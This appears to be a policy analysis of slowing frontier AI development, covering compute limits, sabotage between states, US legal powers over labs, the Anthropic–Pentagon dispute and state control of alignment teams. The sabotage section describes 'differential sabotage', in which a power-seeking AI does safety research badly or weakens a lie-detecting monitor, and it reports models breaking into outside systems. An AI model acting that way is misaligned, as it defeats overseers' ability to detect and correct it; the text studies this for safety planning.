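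Even a well-chosen limit on computing power would become too loose as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer training at the limit after 30 months could reach a capability that would have required about 16 times as much computing power at the start. States would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on better methods. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a slowdown, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold dangerous AI back for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but doubts that a pause could last for decades. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment anyway.

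### Telling alignment research from a recursion

Automated alignment research closely resembles what MAIM is meant to prevent. The AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once while preserving general ability. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of coding or science, the same agents could do capability research on the same chips. Some results would serve both purposes, since a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks also makes it better at engineering. A foreign agency that found thousands of agents running training experiments with little human involvement could reasonably conclude that a recursion had begun.

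On-site inspectors would have trouble too. Scher and colleagues write that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. Their proposed treaty would set up an office to sort restricted research into controlled work, which states would monitor, and prohibited work. The office could answer researchers' questions and move the boundary as the science changed. Under deterrence alone, a lab would have to guess what its rival would tolerate. A cautious lab might then avoid the most heavily automated alignment research, even though a slowdown is valuable largely because it gives that research time.

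A government would reduce the confusion if it told its rival which sites do alignment research, which models they use and how people supervise the work. Carlsmith suggests that states might even build approved data centres in places where rivals could attack them if cooperation broke down. Declaring a site makes undeclared work more suspicious, but it can't prove what happens at the site, and it shows saboteurs where the alignment researchers work.

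Limits on training runs are easier to check. Under the draft treaty, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Alignment agents could still study existing models and run small experiments, but no one could train a much stronger successor, and a recursion can't go far without one. But researchers also discover better algorithms in small experiments, and a lab could save these up and use them all when the slowdown ended. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors confirm that monitored runs use only approved methods. That would make hoarding harder, but it would also restrict alignment researchers, who often need to try new ways of training.

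A rival that could read the results would have less need to guess. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a proposed treaty that slows the AI race while research on alignment and control continues. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, the countries would "let each other see all the AI research". Exchanging results could also make up for a low proportion of research going to alignment. If two countries each produce 90 units of alignment research in a slowdown, and half of each country's work is new to the other, each ends up with 135 units, which is above the baseline.

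Carlsmith thinks sharing information is risky for whichever country is ahead, because a rival could use what it learned in a hidden project. He thinks countries could probably manage this risk for safety results. The evidence needed to approve a new model would be harder to share, because it might include the leading country's most valuable secrets. Governments preparing to sabotage each other would struggle to share either, so deterrence is likely to leave the classification problem in place unless it leads to an agreement.

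### Sabotage that looks like misalignment

States might enforce a slowdown with attacks short of war, such as tampering with code or cutting off power. Alignment teams share computing clusters with capability teams, so an attack on one would often hit both. The harm to alignment might last longer because it can be harder to notice. Engineers notice when corrupted training lowers a new model's scores, but if an attacker corrupts a test for deception so that it finds none, researchers may think they have succeeded.

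Researchers who suspected tampering would have to repeat their work. If they reran every experiment on separate hardware, and each rerun took as much work as the original, the 180 units from the 30-month slowdown would fall to 90. They would do worse than the baseline if rechecking took more than a third of their labour. An attack that also destroyed chips would leave less computing power for the reruns.

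They would also have to work out who or what caused a fault. *AI for AI safety* warns of "differential sabotage", in which a power-seeking AI deliberately does safety research badly while doing other work well. A foreign agency that tampered with safety experiments could leave much the same evidence. If a monitor stops catching lies in one kind of task, an engineer may have made a mistake, or the AI or an intruder may have weakened the monitor.

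A lab that mistakes misalignment for a foreign attack may tighten its security and keep using a dangerous model. A government could make the same mistake and retaliate against a country that had done nothing. The reverse mistake may lead a lab to discard a sound model and lose months, which might be what the attacker wanted. Trusting a dangerous model is the worse mistake. It is probably also the more tempting one, because a company would rather blame a foreign government than admit that its product is unsafe.

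### What nobody has measured

No country has slowed its AI development because of threats, so the labour and share figures used here are assumptions. Two other claims are supported only by argument: that AI will be useful for the hard parts of alignment before it can drive recursive self-improvement, and that sabotage would hurt alignment research more than capability research. There is better evidence that current AI can do some alignment research and that it uses the methods of capability research to do it.

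The voluntary pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 could show where labour goes when capability work stops, but only if the companies publish how much computing power their alignment teams used before, during and after each pause. Even then, the pauses would be an imperfect guide to a forced slowdown, since neither company was also trying to protect itself from a hostile state.

Labs could work out where to set a limit by giving successive models the same chips and the same alignment and capability problems. Some of the alignment problems should have no benchmark, and experts should judge the answers to those without knowing which model wrote them. If each new model improved much more at capability research than at alignment research, a limit low enough to prevent a recursion would probably leave alignment researchers with weak assistants.

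A lab could study the classification problem at little expense by removing the labels from the records of alignment and capability projects and asking inspectors to sort them. If inspectors with full access often failed, a foreign agency watching from outside would almost certainly do worse.

Labs could similarly test how well they diagnose sabotage by planting three kinds of faults: ordinary coding errors, tampering by a team acting as foreign intruders, and damage by a model trained to undermine safety work. Investigators who didn't know the causes would try to identify them. The most important measure would be how often they blamed intruders for something the model had done, because in a real case the lab would then keep using that model for its alignment research.

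## What governments can legally do to control AI labs, and what they have done

A US president would need legal authority to order a frontier lab to stop a training run, give up its chips or move its researchers to alignment. Congress has never passed a law for that purpose, so the president would have to rely on older powers that Congress created with steel, weapons and foreign trade in mind. Each of these powers covers only part of what a lab does.

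### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is probably the most useful of these powers. Title I lets the president give government orders priority. A company must normally accept a "rated" order and fill it before other customers' orders, and an order with the top rating, DX, goes ahead of all others. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. A lab might then have to serve the armed forces before its other customers, and a cloud company might have to give a government project chips it had promised to someone else. Deliberate refusal is a crime, though the maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

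An order must promote the national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government can't use the Act to stop researchers from quitting. Commerce Department rules also let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the product. A supplier can usually also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use. Under these exceptions, a lab could argue that its usage policy is one of its regular terms, that it doesn't sell a version of its model without safeguards, and that an unreleased model is for its own use. But the executive branch controls these rules and could try to rewrite them.

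Courts have had few chances to decide how far the Defense Production Act goes, because companies seldom challenge orders made under it. In March 2020 President Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators, a product it had never made, but the company was already preparing to make them and didn't contest the order.

Title III lets the government lend money, buy products in advance and install equipment in private factories. The government could perhaps use it to pay for secure data centres, but Congress would have to provide the money, and a company can decline the offer.

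Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make labs report on their largest training runs. The order did not require labs to stop a dangerous training run after reporting it. Technology groups threatened to challenge the order, according to NOTUS, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

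Title VII also lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and gives them a defence if they are accused of breaking competition law. If competition law is all that stops the labs from slowing down together, this may be the most useful part of the Act for alignment research, and it doesn't require anyone to seize anything. But officials would have to find that the agreement served national defence, and the government could also use the provision to help labs go faster.

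### Contracts and blacklists

The government is also a large customer. It can refuse to buy from a lab or set conditions on what it buys, and a lab that dislikes the conditions can give up the contract.

A supply-chain-risk designation goes further, because it also affects what contractors may use. Two statutes allow it. One applies to the military's sensitive systems and concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns sabotage or subversion by "any person," which makes it much easier to apply to an American company. Neither statute lets officials tell a company what to research, though a company that stands to lose enough business may change its plans anyway.

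### Emergency powers, export controls and secrecy

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president can block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A president could use the Act to stop a lab from taking money from a Gulf state or selling to Chinese customers, but it doesn't cover dealings purely between Americans. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act did not authorise tariffs, so courts are unlikely to rule that it allows the president to run a lab.

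Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send chips, software or technical knowledge abroad. It also treats sharing controlled knowledge with most foreign nationals inside the United States as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. If a new rule covered training methods, officials could decide which of a lab's foreign researchers were allowed to work on its best models. Many of the top researchers in American AI are Chinese nationals, so this could slow a lab considerably even if the government gave no orders about its research. The controls generally exempt published work, and they don't limit what American staff do with a model inside the United States.

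Secrecy laws give the government narrower powers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security. A lab can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, and labs often protect their training methods as trade secrets anyway. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is stricter because it restricts information about designing nuclear weapons from the moment the information exists, even if someone with no government ties works it out. A model that could explain how to build a nuclear bomb might contain such information, which would give officials a say in how the lab tested and released the model.

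Ordinary AI research has no comparable status. The executive branch can otherwise classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. A lab's alignment results therefore stay outside the classification system until the lab signs a contract that brings them in, which is the most likely way for it to lose the freedom to publish.

### Equity stakes

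The government can also become a part-owner of a company. In August 2025 it took just under 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Congress had already provided as grants. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A smaller stake can give the government more control if it comes with a veto. In June 2025 the government had taken a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which came with a veto over closing plants, moving production abroad and moving the company's headquarters.

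Basu reports that by September 2026 OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, the 5% stake it had offered the government that summer would have been worth about $70 billion, and the 50% stake Senator Sanders wanted about $700 billion. The 5% stake would have given the public a share of the profits but very little say. Even a 50% stake might not have brought control, because under the companies' 2025 structures a nonprofit foundation appointed OpenAI's directors and a trust could elect most of Anthropic's. A government that wanted to influence research would do better to ask for votes or vetoes than for a larger stake.

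### What a president cannot do alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. The companies' presidents were told to keep running the mills for the government. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to seize them. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself, and that neither authorised the seizure. In 1947 Congress had considered allowing the government to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

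Later courts have relied mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against what Congress wanted. Seizing OpenAI by presidential order alone would probably fall into the last category, because Congress let the original DPA's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A president would therefore claim authority under the remaining parts of the Act, and the courts would have to decide whether a power to set priorities and allocate resources includes running a company.

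The one exception is a 1948 military conscription law, still in force, that lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses certain orders for goods meant only for the armed forces. Truman could have used it but did not meet its conditions. Nobody has tested whether an AI model counts as one of the "articles or materials" the law covers.

The other main limit is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation", usually the market price, for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so model weights and training methods probably qualify. The government can also owe compensation for temporary control. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), it had to cover losses from running a mine it had seized during the Second World War.

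Anthropic's share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu, and OpenAI's valuation is $1.4 trillion. At those valuations, buying both labs would cost about $3.4 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government spends in a year. Ackerman's proposal to confiscate the labs without paying their owners would almost certainly fail in court. The government could more easily afford Schneier and Sanders's plan, which is to wait for investors to abandon the companies.

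Regulating the labs would cost the government much less than buying them. A rule that lowers a company's value is rarely a taking if the owners keep a working business. Congress could therefore limit how fast labs develop AI and probably owe them nothing, even if their shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value. A government that mainly wants more time for alignment research has little legal reason to buy the labs.

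An act of Congress could give the president the seizure power that Truman lacked in *Youngstown*, and could fund the compensation. Congress did both for the railways. A 1916 law let the president take control of them in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson did so in December 1917. Congress then based the owners' compensation on their average income over three earlier years, and the railways returned to private management in 1920. The first Atomic Energy Act, in 1946, went further by giving the government ownership of fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. Congress could do something similar with the largest training clusters, or require a licence for the biggest training runs. The First Amendment would still limit its power to ban publication, and it could not pass a law to punish one named company. The more practical difficulty is that a divided Congress legislates slowly compared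 with the pace of AI development.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The harshest use of these powers against a frontier lab so far began as a contract dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the company won an agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were already looser than its terms for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations.

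That autumn the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. To justify these, Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The restrictions were only written terms, since Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

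On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the DPA to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

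The DPA threat matters most for alignment research. An order to retrain Claude so that it never refused a military request would have forced Anthropic's researchers to undo some of their own safety training, whereas an order to supply the existing model without the two clauses would have changed only the contract. The retraining order would have been much harder to defend under the Act, because Anthropic didn't sell such a model. No court had to decide, since Hegseth designated the company instead.

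Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

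The government had relied on both supply-chain statutes, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the case in the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic said it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The company also pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to do so. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation. They weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

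Anthropic won in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum, which officials had written after two of them. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Its only remaining objection was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and broken the older supply-chain statute. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

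Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a critical supplier creates for the military when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work.

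On 25 September the Washington court ruled the other way, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a risk under the 2018 law. The judges' questions in May had suggested they might rule this way. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worrying that it was unpredictable. No lab can fully explain what its models do, so this reasoning would let the department exclude almost any model.

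The two rulings conflict less in law than in spirit, because they apply different statutes with different definitions. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, including the parts that contractors supply, but it can't punish contractors for using Claude elsewhere unless a higher court reverses Lin.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree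 to a rehearing. Since 2018 the full court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

Anthropic lost business because of the designation, but its research didn't change. The company kept both restrictions, and its record share sale still went ahead in November. A smaller lab might have given in. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, so the threat of designation may work mainly on companies that never go to court.

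The courts were also slow. The September ruling came nearly seven months after the designation. At METR's estimated rate, the length of task that AI can complete would have almost quadrupled in that time. If a president unlawfully used the DPA to take over a lab's chips late in the alignment window, judges might well suspend the order at once, as they could have done here. But the window could close before they ruled if they waited for a full hearing, as the Washington court did.

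### Testing before release, and the White House Accord

Apart from this dispute, the US government mostly asked for cooperation in 2026. Under the May agreement with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the tests of their early models, according to GigaLaw. A broader executive order nearly failed when Trump cancelled a signing event on 21 May because he disliked the text. He said that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

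He signed a weaker version less than two weeks later. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that it gives the government access to the most advanced models 30 days before their public release, down from 90 days in the earlier draft. The White House presented this access as voluntary. Even a compulsory version would have done little to lengthen the alignment window, because it concerns when customers get a model, and the lab could already be using that model to build the next one. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict this internal use.

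The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after a run of incidents in which labs' models had broken into outside systems. Trump signed it with OpenAI's president and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Its text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), carries the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and commits each company to four layers of control:

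1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

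The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The first layer is the most relevant to alignment, since it covers models still in training. But the Accord sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop, and no deadline or penalty. The government has no part in the checks. Each company picks its own auditor, which reports to the company's board.

The Accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". It may still have some legal force, because a company that publicly promises an independent audit and doesn't hold one risks a claim that it misled customers or, if it has sold shares to the public, its investors. Basu reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it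 as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". Sacks's reading is generous, since the companies had promised to build controls but had not yet shown that the controls worked.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name gives the government no new powers, but a rival might reasonably wonder whether America was announcing superintelligence in the sense researchers use.

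Less than a week later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The members' departments already hold some of the powers described above, though a president can't create new legal authority by setting up a task force. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House sees frontier AI at least partly as a security matter.

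### How Beijing controls Chinese labs

Chinese labs are mostly private companies too, but the government can direct them without owning them. The Communist Party keeps branches inside large firms. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work, and a company that refuses is unlikely to find an independent court that will side with it. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. An American lab can sue, as Anthropic did, and keep operating while the case is heard.

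Small shareholdings give the Chinese state further influence over companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and gained the right to appoint a director. This is the same idea as the golden share in U.S. Steel, but the Chinese state already has many other ways to put pressure on the company.

China's published rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, mainly govern what the public sees. Companies must file many public services with the internet regulator, and the services' output must reflect "core socialist values". The rules do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. On paper, then, a Chinese lab is fairly free to do internal research, including research on how to build a more capable successor.

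Informal pressure goes further. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The training runs failed repeatedly, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, the state influenced a central research decision without relying on a law or a stake in the company, and unintentionally slowed the lab down. This also suggests that the pressure has limits, because DeepSeek could reverse the decision once it plainly wasn't working.

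Beijing could therefore probably move faster than Washington to order its labs to slow down or spend more on alignment. It could just as quickly order them to race. Foreigners would find either order hard to verify, since much of the government's control over labs leaves no public record.

### From influence to takeover

The American measures differ greatly in how much they let officials decide about research. The table ranks them from least to most control.

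| Measure | Use on American frontier labs by late 2026 | Control over research decisions |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | In force, voluntary | None; companies choose their auditors and report to their own boards |
| Testing before release | In force, voluntary | Almost none; labs can use the model internally |
| Small equity stake without special rights | Proposed | Very little |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Used against Anthropic | Indirect, through lost business |
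| Export controls on weights or methods | Rule on weights issued in 2025, then dropped | Who may work on a model, but not what they do |
| DPA priority order | Threatened against Anthropic | Some of the computing power, while the order lasts |
| Licensing law | Proposed | Which training runs may go ahead |
| Golden share or control of the board | Not used | A veto over major decisions, or the power to make them |
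| Seizure or state ownership under an act of Congress | Not used | All of them |

Some measures' positions in the table depend on their details. A DPA order for a few chips would matter less than an export rule that removed a third of a lab's researchers, and a golden share could cover only the location of the headquarters. The table also doesn't rank the measures by how much they would help alignment. For example, a licensing law that blocked dangerous training runs could lengthen the window considerably while leaving the labs to run themselves.

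Licensing is not a takeover, because officials who can refuse a training run can't choose what the lab does instead. The clearest test of a takeover is whether government officials decide what the lab trains next and how it divides its chips between capabilities, alignment, products and state work. It also matters whether the lab can refuse. Anthropic said no to the Pentagon, lost a customer and kept control of its model, so even the harshest American measure of 2026 was a form of influence, not a takeover.

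Outsiders might not see such a change happen, since the company's name, shareholders and managers could all stay the same, as they did at the steel companies in 1952. But there would probably be signs, such as a DPA order that covered an unreleased model or a fixed share of a lab's training chips, a rule that officials must approve the head of research, or a contract that classified the lab's main research programme and not just its military work. For alignment research, the most useful evidence would be the alignment share before and after the order. A lab that could no longer publish that figure, or change it without permission, would have lost control of its research even if its ownership had not changed.

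## Whether alignment teams would keep working under state control

A government that took over a frontier lab could keep or even enlarge its alignment team. The team would still need its people, access to the newest models, computing power, some authority to delay a release, and outside review. A takeover could easily increase the team's computing power and still damage the other four.

### Resignations and tacit knowledge

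A government can seize a lab's chips, code and model weights, but it can't make researchers stay, and much of what they know isn't written down. This tacit knowledge includes a sense of which surprising results to trust and why a training run went wrong. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard counts this knowledge among a lab's most valuable property.

In a thought experiment by a writer who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, the government forces a lab to retrain its model to stop refusing military requests. The staff comply but take twice as long as usual. Within a month three or four key people leave, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who have strong convictions and enough money to give up their shares. The lab then has to reorganise its research teams, which slows everyone else down. The details are invented, but the guess about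 who would leave first is plausible, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety.

The Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, shows how a large loss of staff can disrupt research. It had about 3,000 employees at its wartime peak. The laboratory history *After Trinity* says the number had fallen to nearly 1,000 by October 1945, while *Norris Bradbury, the man who made Los Alamos* (Bartman, 2024) says about 1,400 stayed. The official account, *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961), says technical activity "came practically to a standstill" in the months after the war. All eight wartime heads of the technical divisions had left by early February 1946.

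State control can't explain these departures by itself, because the state had controlled Los Alamos all along. Truslow and Smith write that people also left because the laboratory had finished its task, universities and companies were offering better salaries, soldiers wanted to go home, and nobody knew what the laboratory would do next. Some scientists also objected to making more weapons. During the war, most of the same people had put up with secrecy, Army rule and bad housing because they believed in the work. Alignment researchers would probably also stay with a state project that they thought would make AI safer, but many might leave one whose main purpose was to beat China.

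Los Alamos did recover. Its new director, Norris Bradbury, put experienced insiders in charge of nearly every division and brought back some former staff as consultants. He also announced that the government would stop paying for moves home in September 1946, which forced undecided staff to choose whether to stay. By that November the laboratory had a new type of reactor running. Recovery took roughly a year, fast enough to save the institution, but a similar delay would use up a 12-month alignment window.

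Automation may make resignations less damaging. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, which breaks under pressure, with one in which 15 executives oversee automated research. The government could handle the second lab much as it handles a defence contractor. But while AI agents already do well on faults that public benchmarks measure, people still have to check the conceptual alignment research. If the senior researchers left, the lab would lose the people it needs for the work AI does worst.

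### Clearances for foreign researchers

A government that vetted lab staff as strictly as it vets weapons scientists could also lose people who wanted to stay. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Some of them are American citizens, so rules based on nationality would affect fewer people, though possibly still a large number. When Meta named the first 11 researchers for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all were immigrants and seven came from China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

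Anthropic was briefly subject to such a rule in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it cut off access for all of them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

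Those 18 days were about 5% of a year, so even a complete stop to alignment work would have reduced the year's output only slightly. A lasting rule would reduce it much more. If foreign nationals did 40% of a team's work and had to wait six months for clearance, the team would lose a fifth of its output for the year. Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff from frontier models altogether but dropped the idea after companies objected, according to reporting that Just Security cites.

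Just Security recommends vetting employees according to what they can access. Most staff would need only a basic check. People who query unreleased models or test them for help with weapons would face a closer review of their foreign contacts, and the few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest review. This is much better than a ban, but it would still burden alignment teams heavily, because they work with unreleased models every day and sometimes remove safeguards to see what a model does without them. Chinese nationals might have to stay out of some weapons-related tests, because under arms-export rules the government would refuse them a licence by default.

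In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help AI companies protect their models, including by vetting staff. That help could shorten the wait for vetting. In a takeover, letting people continue their existing work while investigators checked them would matter even more.

### Compartments around the newest models

Even researchers with security clearances may not see enough to do their work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted on compartmentalization, which limits each worker's knowledge to what the job requires. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) recounts that many of the project's workers didn't know they were making a bomb.

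Alignment research is harder to divide up than running a uranium plant, which someone can do well without knowing what the uranium is for. To find out why a model lies to its testers, a researcher may need its training data, the rewards it received, its internal activity and records of how it behaves with real users. If four separate groups hold these, each may notice something slightly odd without any of them finding the fault.

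The Manhattan Project also offers a better example. Scientists inside Los Alamos could discuss one another's problems fairly freely, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the first director, held regular meetings for them across divisions. The restrictions on sharing information were mostly between sites. A state AI project could similarly put alignment researchers inside the compartment that trains the newest model. It would then have to trust them with nearly everything a spy would want, which a project created to keep out spies may be unwilling to do.

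### Computing power, and what a takeover would yield

A state can supply computing power more easily than experienced staff. It could pool the chips of several labs, and jhallard thinks existing data centres could change hands within weeks, though adapting another lab's algorithms and tools might take longer.

The simple model's baseline is 120 units of alignment work over 12 months. In a hypothetical takeover, work stops for three months while some staff resign, officials vet the rest and engineers merge systems. The table uses illustrative numbers to add the effects of a merger and a change in priorities.

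| Case | Months worked | Labour per month | Alignment share | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 12 | 100 | 10% | 120 |
| Takeover halts work for three months | 9 | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| Merging labs also doubles the labour | 9 | 200 | 10% | 180 |
| The alignment share then falls to 4% | 9 | 200 | 4% | 72 |

The share of labour spent on alignment matters more here than the length of the halt. With doubled labour and a 10% share, the project could halt for six months and still match the baseline. With a 4% share, it would produce only 96 units, below the baseline, even if it never stopped. After a three-month halt, it would need a share of about 6.7% to match the baseline.

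This comparison is generous to the merger, because merging labs doesn't create any chips. Two equal labs that stayed separate would do 240 units between them, so the merged project's 180 would be a loss of a quarter. The merger helps only if the labs had been duplicating each other's work or keeping it secret. Suppose a fraction *n* of each lab's work was new to the other lab and available to it. Each could then draw on

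120 × (1 + *n*)

units, which reaches 180 when *n* is one-half. A merger would therefore do little for labs that already shared most of their safety research, and a requirement to share it might achieve as much without a takeover.

A halt would also remove more work if it came late in the window. If effective labour doubles every four months, losing the first three months of the window removes about 10% of the work, while losing the last three removes about 46%. Governments tend to act once they are alarmed, which would probably be late in the window. Less alignment work would be lost if the halt also stopped capability research everywhere, since the window would then close later, but a rival wouldn't stop its own research just because the US government was reorganising US labs.

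A government project created for security reasons could well cut the share of resources it gives to alignment, especially if a war brought it new missions. Private companies have made such cuts too. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control systems much smarter than people. Both men left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI.

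A private alignment team isn't secure either, and a public promise of computing power, such as the 20% OpenAI had offered, may mean little if nobody can check whether it is kept. But after leaving OpenAI, Leike was able to join Anthropic within weeks and lead alignment research there. If the government had merged the labs, a researcher who quit in protest would have no other American lab with comparable models to join, and would have to give up frontier work or move abroad.

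### Authority to delay a release

An alignment team that finds a serious fault needs someone to act on it. Company executives may lose customers by delaying a release, while a government project could ignore sales. The US government had already gained some control over access to models without a takeover. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

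Officials may use this power for reasons unrelated to alignment. Anthropic said the June directive didn't specify the security concern behind it. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it found that the technique exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

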